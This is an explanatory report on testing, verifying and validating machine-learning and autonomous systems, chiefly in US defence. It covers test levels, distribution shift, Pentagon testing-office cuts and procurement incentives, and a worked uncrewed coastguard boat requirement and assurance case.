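# Testing, verifying and validating autonomous and machine-learning systems for real operating conditions

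## What testing means for a system that learns

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a delegated task without continuous human control, such as a car that drives itself, a drone that flies a search pattern, or a program that sorts X-rays by urgency. Many such systems rely on machine learning, in which developers adjust a mathematical model over many examples until its outputs are mostly right, rather than writing out the procedure themselves. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, which is the delegation of a task, from artificial intelligence, which is one means of getting the task done. Engineers have also automated many tasks with hand-written rules. The Department regards testing those programs as ordinary software testing and attributes the new difficulties almost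 entirely to learning.

Before anyone relies on a system that learns, somebody has to find out whether it works, in what conditions, and for whom. Practitioners call this work test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in August 2026, describes the purpose of TEVV as providing evidence that a system can meet an organisation's goals while keeping harm low. The meanings of the four terms are still unsettled, and NIST asked for comments on them when it published the draft.

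### Four words and one detector

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline that borrows from existing international standards, has workable definitions. Evaluation, the broadest term, means judging by a documented method whether or how far something meets stated criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, in which a fixed, repeatable procedure produces a measurement, such as a score on a set of inputs. Interviewing users is another. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A supplier can verify a product against the contract alone, but validation, as NIST points out, also requires knowledge of the user, the use and the context.

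An invented example shows how far verification and validation can diverge. An army buys a detector that flags vehicles in aerial photographs, under a contract that requires 95 per cent of all its answers to be correct. Testers run it on 10,000 image tiles, of which 100 contain a vehicle. The detector flags 60 of those 100 and raises false alarms on 200 empty tiles. It is therefore correct on 9,760 tiles, or 97.6 per cent, and passes verification.

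The detector performs poorly for the analysts who have to use it. It finds 60 per cent of real vehicles (its recall), and 23 per cent of its alarms are right (its precision). It misses forty vehicles, and the analysts may well stop looking at its alarms because more than three in four are false. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored 99 per cent for accuracy. The system therefore fails validation, even though the arithmetic is correct and the supplier kept to the contract.

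The obvious fix is to write recall and precision into the contract. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) lists both, along with accuracy, as commonly used measures. A better specification turns some of the validation work into verification, but not all of it. The improved detector might reach its required figures on clear midday photographs and fall short of them in haze, or raise a correct alarm after the vehicle has driven off. Users discover some of these needs only when they try the system.

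### The traditional sequence in defence

Armed forces divided up this work long before machine learning. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study by a US scientific advisory body for the Air Force, describes how the service has tested aircraft since 1951, when it put its testing under one organisation, partly to reduce the accident rate.

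Developmental testing, which is mostly verification, comes first. Engineers test components, then subsystems, then hardware and software together, to find faults and to check that the design meets its technical specifications and the contract. For an aircraft, the most basic question at this stage is whether it is safe to fly. Operational testing, which is mostly validation, follows. Independent testers have typical users operate the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. They assess whether the users can accomplish a mission with it, including whether it is effective, whether a unit can keep it running, and whether it survives enemy action.

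The Air Force has traditionally treated developmental and operational testing as separate phases, with a system having to pass the first before entering the second. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both goes to the field. The service declares an "initial operating capability" once an ordinary unit can use the system effectively, and a "full operational capability", often years later, once the system has been shown to perform all its intended missions. Testing and development end at that second milestone.

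The Pentagon's guidance on AI has kept the division between developmental and operational testing. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, and the Department of Defense (2025) added a companion volume for autonomous systems that September. Practice is looser than the guidance. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The audit found that, as of February 2026, the oversight list of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one fast-track route to fielding. Staff in that office warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required operational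 tests. The auditors identified a risk but found no confirmed case of a fielded weapon with an undetected fault.

### Where learning breaks the sequence

The National Academies concluded that testing processes which had served most weapons well for 70 years fail when testers apply them to AI. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body that works for the US government, takes the milder view that the basic steps survive. Testers still identify the tasks, choose measurable outcomes, list the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and pick test points from which they can infer performance across the conditions. Machine learning changes how well the standard techniques for each step work. The milder view is more useful because it helps testers find the step that fails, which is mainly the last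 one, inferring performance in untested conditions from the points tested.

A conventional program follows written rules, so a tester who finds a fault can look for the faulty rule. A learned model's behaviour depends instead on numerical parameters set during training. A computer vision model may have hundreds of millions of them and a large language model billions, and individual parameters generally have no plain meaning in terms of the task. Traditional measures of how thoroughly a test exercises a program, such as the share of lines of code it runs, also lose their value. A simple image-recognition network performs the same arithmetic on every picture, so testing it on one photograph can run nearly all the code and reveal almost nothing about what the network will do with the next. Porter and colleagues regard the opacity of learned systems as an obstacle to testing, since a tester who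 does not know what drives a system's decisions has no basis for predicting them in an untested situation. They also report that proprietary claims had already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for the people testing them.

Nobody can write a specification that covers every input to a machine-learning system. For a conventional function, an engineer can often state the right output for each permitted input. Nobody can do that for "flag the vehicles", because nobody can describe what every vehicle looks like from every angle in every light, which is the reason for using machine learning. Testers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and Seif and colleagues note that a comprehensive oracle is often infeasible. In practice, people label a sample of pictures by hand, and the test covers that sample. The National Academies regard it as certain that a model in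 service will encounter conditions absent from its training data, which is a form of distribution shift. The specification doesn't define the correct output for those conditions, so verification has nothing to check against.

Gaps between test points matter less for physical systems because their behaviour mostly changes smoothly from one point to the next. If an aircraft handles well at two altitudes, engineers can reasonably expect it to handle well halfway between, and they can use physics to predict exceptions, such as abrupt changes near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns that many common machine-learning techniques give no such assurance. A very small change in the input can sharply change the output, and in most cases testers have no theory for predicting where this will happen. Failures may be scattered throughout the operating conditions rather than concentrated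 at the edges, where testers would look for them. Standard statistical test plans assume continuity when estimating performance between tested points, so they tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is.

The Department acknowledges that such a statistical test plan may still measure average performance. Measuring worst-case performance requires a separate effort, in which testers deliberately search for failures and use each result to choose the next test. A commander will want to know both, because a detector that performs very well on average can still perform very badly in the worst case.

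The remaining difference is that retraining a model produces, for the tester's purposes, a new system. Developers retrain when conditions change or new data arrive. Conventional software gets updates too, but an engineer can usually trace which functions a code change affects. The effects of changed training data are much harder to follow, and NIST observes that training examples can interact in ways that defy analysis. Retraining on the same data can also produce a different model, because training involves chance. Seif and colleagues mention random starting values and the random order of the examples. A retrained detector that has learned to recognise a new type of lorry may therefore have become worse at recognising an old one. Testers have to check it on the old conditions as well as the new, and for worst-case errors as well as averages. Some systems also go on learning in service, without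 a formal release of a new version.

The traditional sequence fails most plainly here because retraining continues after the last stage of testing. The Department's answer is to treat testing as a continuum that begins in early development and continues after fielding. This is sensible, but it requires many more tests, and each needs people, time and a place to run.

### Three levels of test

A test result also depends on how much of the system the test covers. It helps to separate three levels, shown here with the vehicle detector.

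| Level | What the testers run | What they want to know | The vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The learned component alone, usually on stored data | How often is it right, and how bad are its worst errors? | Image tiles go in, flags come out |
| Whole system | The component with its sensors, computers and other software | Do the parts work together and meet the specification? | Camera, aircraft, detector and display on a test flight |
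| System with its users and mission | The equipment in the hands of typical users, in realistic conditions | Can these people do their job with it? | Analysts search for vehicles that an opponent is trying to hide |

The National Academies divide systems similarly, from a single "element", such as a route planner, up to a "joint cognitive system", such as a pilot and an aircraft, where neither the human nor the machine could achieve the result alone. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office splits the top level in two, separating the fit between people and machine from the mission as a whole.

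A model's good test result does not carry over to the whole system, because the other parts change what goes into the model and what happens to its output. The Department of Defense cites a dirty camera lens and a new piece of lightweight hardware as changes that could make an AI component less effective. Components that worked separately can also behave in unforeseen ways once engineers join them. With conventional equipment, engineers handle this by testing each unit and then the connections between units. NIST explains that this method suits AI less well because it is hard to reason about how an unpredictable component affects whatever depends on it. A system can also perform better than its model's score suggests. For example, software that combines the detector's output over many frames might make up for a model that often errs on single pictures.

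People are the main reason for another gap, between how the whole system performs and whether the mission succeeds. Users decide when to trust the system, and the Department of Defense calls that trust well calibrated when their reliance on the system matches its actual performance. A technically sound detector fails its mission if analysts ignore it, or if they believe it in conditions where it is weak. Workload and the choice of test subjects also matter. For assessing the quality of training, the Department wants representative soldiers and rules out engineers, contractors and hand-picked "golden" crews. These issues remain under full autonomy because, as Porter and colleagues note, a human still issues the initial orders. AI agents, which are systems built on language models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, also take instructions from people.

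The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, says that technical measures of modules and systems may not correlate directly with operational performance. This is expert judgement, not a measurement, and the gap between the two surely varies from system to system. Finding its size for a given system requires measuring both technical and operational performance.

All of this makes the test environment, meaning any setting in which people run a system to gather evidence, more important than it is for conventional equipment. A test supports a claim about use only as far as the test resembles use. Engineers testing an aircraft wing can use physics to work out which differences between the test and real use they can ignore. With a learned system, they often do not know whether the season, the camera or the operators' habits will matter until they have tried them.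 The Department of Defense expects an AI model to behave quite differently in a laboratory than in real operational use. It also warns that a model trained on unrepresentative data will probably be ineffective, but may look effective if the test data are unrealistic too. A larger test of the same kind would not expose the fault, so testers need somewhere realistic to run the system under different conditions. Without it, they can add evidence to an assurance case, the structured argument that a system is fit for its use, and still be unable to support its central claim.

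## Why testing lags behind deployment

In 2023 weak testing was slowing the US Air Force's adoption of AI. The National Academies reported that the service was adopting AI mostly as prototypes, demonstrations and upgrades to existing equipment, and would not succeed with it until it could test it properly. By 2026 the US military was using at least some kinds of AI before it could test them properly. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks, describe how US Central Command used a commercial language model to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign Operation Epic Fury. They also judge that no office in the Pentagon can independently evaluate such models on the scale required.

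The 2023 study found that Air Force testers relied on "ad hoc and bespoke" procedures, which could serve a single project but did not scale and gave inconsistent results. The Air Force had no body of AI experts to draw on and no service-wide policy for testing autonomous systems. It also lacked a standard, repeatable process for measuring how well people and AI systems work together. However, the committee found that most of the projects it reviewed followed sound commercial practice.

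Testing lags behind deployment for several reasons, which need different remedies. An official can waive a rule that slows testing in an afternoon, but training a tester takes much longer.

### Models change faster than tests finish

May Casterline, who co-chaired the National Academies committee, told Federal News Network that the existing approach to testing, with its fixed, slow milestones, could not keep up with models that need retraining as fast as field conditions change.

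On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth widened the gap between testing and deployment by ordering officials to arrange for troops to get the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He gave the order in his AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, and made the 30-day target a primary criterion for buying models. Kane and Chaudhry report how long other steps take.

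| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Deploying a newly released model (the strategy's target) | 30 days |
| Getting a security clearance for a new engineer | Most of a year |
| Accrediting a Pentagon-owned computing facility | 6 to 18 months, or over two years for classified or complex systems |
| Getting authority to operate software on a government network | 12 to 18 months |

These figures are good evidence that approvals are slow, but none of them measures the time needed to test how well a model does its job. An authority to operate, for example, certifies that software is secure enough for the network. The figures are weaker evidence that 30 days is too short for an evaluation, because the time an evaluation takes depends on what the testers have ready beforehand.

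If a thorough evaluation takes four months and a vendor releases a new model every three, each evaluation describes a model that the vendor has already replaced. Doubling the number of testers would let them evaluate two models at once, but each result would still arrive a month after the replacement. To have results within 30 days of a release, testers need to have computers cleared for the work, a settled procedure, and a held-out operational dataset ready beforehand. A held-out operational dataset represents the conditions of use and contains only data the developers have never seen. Extra staff could help by preparing these before the release.

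### Too few testers

The shortage of skilled people predates the recent cuts. In 2021, a national commission on AI called the Pentagon's lack of AI talent one of its greatest impediments, according to a December 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

The cuts affected the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee operational testing independently of the armed services. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth reduced it to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), allowed seven days to send dismissal notices and end contractor support. He justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found redundant functions, not required by law, that hampered rapid deployment of the best systems. He expected the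 cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

Accounts differ on how many people the office had before the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a total of 94, which would make the cut slightly more than half. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter from members of Congress that puts the civilian posts alone at 126. The tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. On those figures, the office lost two-thirds of its civilian posts, then regained about a quarter of them. The cyber programme returned to nine of its original ten posts, while the land warfare group went from 19 to four and then to five.

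The office also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributes to several factors. There were about three programmes per authorised civilian post before the staff cut and nearly six just after it. If the list has not changed since, there were a little under four in January 2026. This measure is crude, since it includes some administrative posts and leaves out military staff. But it shows that the shorter list offset part of the staff cut, although the programmes removed from the list still exist.

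Staff who oversee individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The end of contractor support also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have influenced their views, and GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. The office oversees weapons of every kind, so the cuts affect AI only indirectly. On AI specifically, Kane and Chaudhry write that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

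The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, a much smaller office, deals with AI directly. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that a GAO review published that October found the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A working council that the division runs did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the department accepted GAO's recommendations to address the division's staffing needs and give the council a charter.

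The division was set up to guide and educate other offices, so its three people are only part of the Pentagon's AI testing workforce. But Kane and Chaudhry say that in practice it has taken on assurance, and that it began building clearer testing processes in the spring of 2026 but then lost staff to a buyout scheme and a return-to-office order. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports more than 300 AI projects under way in the Pentagon.

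### Data, models and benchmarks in the vendor's hands

A trained tester still needs access to the system. If a vendor offers a model only as an online service, a tester can send it inputs and score the outputs, but cannot check which conditions the training data left out or whether it included some of the test questions. The tester may also be unable to confirm that troops are using the version that passed.

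Contracts are a major reason testing lags behind deployment. Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon often cannot use data from its own operations to train AI because its vendor contracts did not secure the rights. The problem was known well before 2026. When GAO interviewed 13 companies in 2023 about how they buy AI, they named intellectual property and data rights as a key concern. USNI News' *GAO Report on DoD Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2023), which reproduces GAO's summary, adds that several of the Pentagon's informal buying aids already advised buyers to consider these rights.

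Hegseth's strategy addresses part of the problem. Officials who refuse a data request from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days, and programme managers must make contractors document their interfaces well enough for another company to connect new components. Both measures should help engineers, but neither gives testers a right to a vendor's model or training data. The strategy adds other contract terms, such as permission for "any lawful use", so the department could have asked for test access too.

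It is unclear how common the problem is. The evidence consists of expert assertion and testers' experience in earlier programmes. Counting contracts by what they withhold would be more useful than issuing more warnings.

Buyers without their own data and test equipment rely on the vendor's results, which Kane and Chaudhry call the "rent-a-bench" model. An honest benchmark score can still be of little use to a commander, because the vendor chose the tasks and may have tuned the model towards them. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark that measures how often language models make things up, on which models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models may score differently, but with a range that wide, a good score on one task is weak evidence of performance on the next. Buyers may also lack the expertise to question a score. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence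 Acquisitions* (2026), some officials at federal agencies said they had difficulty finding technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals.

Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of frontier models for its most highly classified networks, without a matching increase in the means to evaluate them. The latest public accuracy figures for Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, date from 2024.

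### Rewards for fielding

Hegseth's January strategy is unusually explicit about incentives. The chief AI office must rank projects by speed and impact, report on them every month, and measure how quickly the leading ones deploy. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

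A manager under these rules gains nothing obvious from a test that finds a fault but delays fielding by two months. Measuring mission impact could in principle reward quality, if it is done well. Measuring usage cannot, because analysts who trust a poor detector too much will use it heavily and so give it a high score.

Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to fast fielding, along with contracting and hiring rules. He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as operational risks. The strategy sets no comparable target for the quality of test evidence. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 named assurance as one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point out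 that it made no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it.

Testing also lags because testers lack realistic environments. The National Academies found that the Air Force had no service-wide infrastructure for testing autonomous systems, individually or together, and the state of the test ranges adds to the problem.

### The argument over speed

Hegseth regards military AI as a race in which troops have to do without any capability that is waiting for approval, and he concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Many of the approval processes date from a time when equipment rarely changed. A radar is still the same after waiting eighteen months for a certificate, but a language model is several generations out of date by then, so the certificate covers a version nobody would choose to use.

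Much of this is common ground. Kane and Chaudhry think many non-statutory barriers should have been removed long ago. Even Senator Warren and her colleagues, whose letter attacks the cuts to the test office, cite an earlier GAO finding that the department's test policies do not consistently reflect leading practices, such as involving testers early.

The strategy also treats use as a source of evidence. It calls for continuous field experiments in which operators try a system, report back within days and receive an improved version. The argument for this is strong for learned systems, because nobody can list in advance all the conditions a model will meet, and no test range can reproduce all the conditions of real use, including tired operators and an enemy who adapts.

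Using a system in the field produces evidence about it only if somebody records what happened and finds out what the right answer was. An analyst who follows up a false alarm learns that it was false, but a vehicle that the detector missed usually leaves no trace in the log. Field feedback can therefore make a detector seem to miss fewer vehicles than it does. Follow-up is also not guaranteed. In the GAO survey that KJZZ describes, officials answered for ten AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the case for learning through use depends on this monitoring.

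Kane and Chaudhry reply to the case for speed that the department "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem". A waiver removes the obligation to produce a piece of evidence, which saves the time the test would have taken but leaves the commander without the result. It does not supply the engineers, computers, data and evaluation methods that the department lacks. The two sides are partly talking about different delays. A waiver helps when a finished system is waiting for a signature, but if the system is waiting because nobody is free to test it, the waiver sends it out untested.

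The evidence on which delay is more common is incomplete. The strategy required first demonstrations of its seven leading projects within six months. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed that deadline in July 2026, even though it had a board for removing barriers, and made no statement about the projects' status. The missed deadline fits their view that capacity is the tighter limit, but projects miss deadlines for many reasons.

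Kane and Chaudhry also claim, less securely, that skimping on evaluation will slow adoption because operators bypass systems they do not trust. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, similarly warns that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption, and wants testing modernised rather than eliminated. This is plausible, but in the opening example of Kane and Chaudhry's essay, Central Command used a language model very heavily although, by their account, nobody could evaluate it adequately. They also worry that articulate, precise-looking recommendations make people defer to a model too readily. Distrust and excessive deference may both occur, among different users or at different times, so a lack of testing does not reliably reduce use. The better argument for testing is that it helps commanders judge when to rely on a system, however widely it is used.

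### Guidance and capacity

Another common explanation is that testers have no guidance to follow, which was largely true in 2023. That year GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and no timetable for producing any, and the National Academies complained of a lack of formal guidance on testing it. The Pentagon has since issued a manual, a framework and several guidebooks on the subject.

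In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the current rules of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, and the policies around it. They invented two programmes, one with AI and one with conventional software, broke each into steps, and followed both through the documents and decisions that the planning phase requires. For each property that sets AI apart, they judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support at the point where a programme office would need it.

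The rules proved a workable foundation for testing AI and delivering it in small increments. They offered weaker support, or none, for managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain, and handling performance that drifts over time. Those gaps matter because these are areas where learned systems differ from ordinary software. An office following the rules would know that it had to test its model, but might not know which changes in the data should trigger another test. Many of the AI-specific controls are also in supplementary documents rather than the ones programme offices work from, so each office has to interpret them for itself.

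This desk exercise used an imaginary programme, so it can show what the documents contain but not what busy officials do with them. Even so, it is evidence against the view that missing guidance is the main obstacle to testing. The offices best placed to apply the guidance shrank between 2023 and 2026, even as the amount of guidance grew.

Scattered guidance also increases the need for staff, since someone has to know where the relevant passage is and how it applies to a given system. Officials in the GAO survey said better access to people who knew the guidelines would help them. Spending on people and test equipment would therefore do more good than spending the same money on another handbook, though clear rules on retraining and drift are still worth writing.

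### What evidence before use costs in time

Medical devices are one case where a regulator requires evidence before deployment. In the United States, a company usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell diagnostic software. For most AI-based devices, the company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA aims to decide these cases within 90 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. For the riskiest devices, which need stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness, the target is 180 days, or longer if the agency consults an outside panel.

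Even the shorter review takes three times as long as the Pentagon allows for deploying a new model. It begins only after the company has gathered its evidence, and gathering that evidence can take much longer than the review. Patients who would benefit from the device have to wait. The shorter route also sets a lower standard, because it requires equivalence to an older product rather than proof of benefit.

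If every retrained version needed a new application, these delays would be intolerable. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The company states which changes it intends to make and how it will test each one, and it can then release updates that stay within the plan without applying again. This moves work to the start of the project, because the developer has to decide then what it may later want to change and what evidence would justify the change. Carmakers already use real-world data to test and improve their systems continuously, according to Federal News Network. Casterline doubts that the armed forces could copy commercial practice directly, because they often operate where sending data back to a central site is difficult, and they need to model rare events that no commercial supplier covers.

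## Stating what the system must do, and where

Before the first trial, testers need a written statement of the system's mission, its operational domain, the requirements it must meet there, and the results that would lead the buyer to accept it. Each depends on the one before it, so a vague mission produces requirements that nobody can test. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), engineers can write workable requirements for hardware, power and communications, but often cannot do so for autonomous behaviour.

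A coastguard might, for example, want an uncrewed ten-metre boat to patrol the approaches to a harbour day and night, all year round. The boat must report what it finds and keep clear of small craft such as fishing skiffs and dinghies. An operator ashore watches several of these boats and can stop any of them.

### From mission to operational domain

The operational domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The coastguard describes the boat's domain using four factors, each with three levels.

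| Factor | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea state (wave height) | Under 0.5 m | 0.5 to 1.25 m | 1.25 to 2.5 m |
| Light | Day | Twilight | Night |
| Visibility | Over 5 km | 1 to 5 km | 200 m to 1 km |
| Traffic (small craft within 2 km) | 1 | 2 to 5 | 6 to 15 |

Any level of one factor can occur with any level of the others, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Adding rain as a fifth factor with three levels would give 243. The coastguard therefore has a good reason to keep the list short, but each time it leaves out a factor it assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the factor does not matter.

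The 81 combinations organise the tests, but they do not guarantee that the boat behaves the same way throughout any one of them, because a learned detector can behave very differently in similar conditions. For example, a clear day with one craft nearby can include low sun glinting off the water or a white hull against white foam, and either might cause camera detection to fail even if it works well in the rest of that combination.

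The Department of Defense recommends using operational modelling to find the right factors. Developers draw storyboards of the system's tasks, including each exchange with people and other equipment, and operators check them. A harbour pilot reviewing the coastguard's storyboard might point out that the fishing fleet returns together at dusk, or that children paddle kayaks along the breakwater in August. The method depends on such people being available and correct.

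### Repairing a vague requirement

The coastguard's first draft reads, "The boat shall avoid small craft safely in all conditions." An experienced skipper would know how to follow that instruction. The international collision regulations are hardly more precise, since they require mariners to act "in ample time" and to pass "at a safe distance". People who write instructions for crews leave many assumptions unstated because they can rely on the crew to fill them in, but the designers and testers of an autonomous system need those assumptions spelled out.

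Attempts to fix a requirement often go wrong in one of two ways. The Department gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Systems engineers who lack experience of autonomy may specify the behaviour in so much detail that the rules conflict, as with "the arm shall not touch objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". If they instead list the objects to avoid, the list can never include everything that might turn up in the workspace. Or they may delete every statement about behaviour as untestable, which leaves the designer with little more than the general aim.

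The Department of Defense warned in its February guidebook that comparisons with human performance are hard to test. A requirement that the boat spot craft "as well as a human lookout", for example, could mean the best lookout or the average one, at their sharpest or on a typical watch. The September guidebook nevertheless recommends human performance as a baseline. The coastguard could follow both pieces of advice by putting twenty trained lookouts through the same encounters as the boat and writing the resulting figure into the requirement. However, the Department concedes that relevant human standards do not always exist.

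Some requirements in official policy are just as vague. US autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Department acknowledges that someone will have to turn this requirement into a testable hypothesis. It also expects difficulty testing systems against its ethical principles for AI, because good measures for those principles are not yet established.

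For the boat, the repair consists of replacing each loose word. "Small craft" becomes a range of lengths, "avoid" becomes a distance, and "all conditions" becomes the 81 combinations. "Safely" needs the most work, because it hides a success rate, a level of confidence and a judgement about harm. The new version reads:

> In each of the 81 combinations, when a craft 3 to 12 metres long is on course to pass within 100 metres, the boat shall detect it and keep at least 100 metres away in at least 95 per cent of encounters. Testers shall show this with 90 per cent confidence. A closer pass is a failure and could alarm the other crew or swamp their craft. A collision could kill them, and a single one stops the trials.

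The 90 per cent confidence level means that a boat whose true success rate is below 95 per cent has at most a one-in-ten chance of passing the test by luck. The words "in each" also matter, because a boat that performs very well by day but hits dinghies in fog could still pass on an average over the whole domain.

The required success rate must depend on the consequences of failure. A boat that meets 20 craft on each patrol and keeps a safe distance from 95 per cent of them will pass too close to one per patrol, on average. The coastguard might tolerate that if it usually does no more than annoy the other crew, but even one collision in a hundred patrols would be unacceptable. Collisions therefore need a separate, much stricter limit.

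The requirement does not mention cameras, radar or machine learning. The Department advises buyers to state what the system should do and leave the method to the designer, unless the method itself matters. It regards the use of AI as a design choice. It also wants buyers to record the constraints they have assumed and define which decisions the machine may make. The coastguard still has to say whether the boat may leave its patrol route without the operator's approval to avoid another craft, and what should happen if that craft suddenly turns towards it.

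### Why testers should join early

A requirement can be testable in principle but impractical to test. If the boat has to pass separately in every combination, it needs at least 3,645 encounters, even if it never fails. Some of those have to take place on foggy nights in a rough sea with a dozen craft nearby, and testers can't arrange those conditions at will. The coastguard's planners may not realise how much testing this requires when they write "in each of the 81 combinations", but a tester would see it at once.

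For this reason the Department of Defense asks for testers to join before the requirements are final, and to judge both whether a test is conceivable and whether an affordable test programme could produce the evidence. It also wants them involved in contracts. Suppose the boat turns away from a skiff. The testers need to know whether it turned because it detected the skiff or was turning anyway, since only a response to the skiff suggests that it will avoid the next one. To find out, they need instruments inside the decision software, which the buyer will not get unless the contract provides for them.

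For some weapons, testers must be involved early. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, a Pentagon review panel must verify that there are plans to test it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy interference. Much of the other guidance is advisory, including the September guidebook, which is explicitly not a directive. A programme manager who brings in testers late may therefore not be breaking any rule.

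### Acceptance criteria and certification by task

Acceptance criteria are decisions that the buyer commits to before seeing the results. The coastguard might allow the boat to operate in any combination where it has met the 95 per cent requirement, and keep it out of the others until a new version passes. The coastguard should also name who can make exceptions and require a written reason for each one.

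This comes close to what the Department of Defense calls task-based certification. Testers judge whether a system can perform the tasks its mission depends on, instead of only checking individual requirements. They certify it for some tasks before others, much as human trainees qualify in stages. The boat's first certificate might cover daytime patrols with visibility over 5 km, in the two lower sea states and the two lower levels of traffic. These conditions form four combinations, which need at least 180 encounters instead of 3,645.

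The coastguard gets a useful boat sooner and can extend the certificate as evidence comes in. The Department notes some drawbacks, including the expense of building realistic scenarios and some subjectivity in scoring complicated tasks. Somebody also has to notice when fog closes in during a patrol and the boat leaves its certified conditions, and an operator watching several boats on screens may be slow to do so. A visibility sensor on board could raise the alarm, but the testers would have to test that as well.

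A certificate also covers a particular version of the software. After each retraining, the certifying authority must decide whether the change is large enough to require new trials. It can decide this consistently only if the coastguard has written down a rule.

### The assurance case

An assurance case uses an argument to connect claims about a system to the evidence for them, and the argument is the part people most easily leave out. Trial reports prove that the trials took place, but someone still has to explain why the coastguard can infer anything about the system's performance in January from encounters in June.

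The Department recommends starting with one broad claim and breaking it into smaller ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. It also asks developers to record and answer "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. This work should be done alongside the design, so that a weak claim can still lead to a change in the boat.

The coastguard's broad claim is that the boat can patrol the harbour approaches without endangering small craft. A short version of the case might look like this:

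| Claim | Evidence | Argument that joins them | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 81 combinations cover the conditions the boat will meet | A year of weather and ship-tracking records | Conditions outside the domain were rare, and the boat stays in port when they occur | Most small craft carry no tracking transponder |
| The boat meets the 95 per cent requirement in each combination | Sea trials in 20 combinations, simulation in the other 61 | The simulation matched the trials wherever both exist, so it holds elsewhere | The detector reacts differently to simulated fog and real fog |
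| A missed craft rarely leads to a collision | Tests of an emergency stop triggered by a simple, separate monitor (a form of runtime assurance) | The monitor does not depend on the learned detector | Both use the same radar |
| The boat in service is the boat that passed | Software version records | Nobody can install a new version without a review | The review underestimates the effect of retraining |

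The case is weakest in the second row. The testers have checked the simulation only in combinations of conditions they could reach at sea, which are probably the easier ones, and they assume it is also accurate on rough, foggy nights. The Department of Defense cautions that a simulation approved for conventional software must be validated again before it is used with a learned component, because the component can respond to details of its input that people and older software ignore. Another hundred daytime encounters would not fix this weakness. Ten real encounters in fog could help more, even though ten are far too few to meet the requirement.

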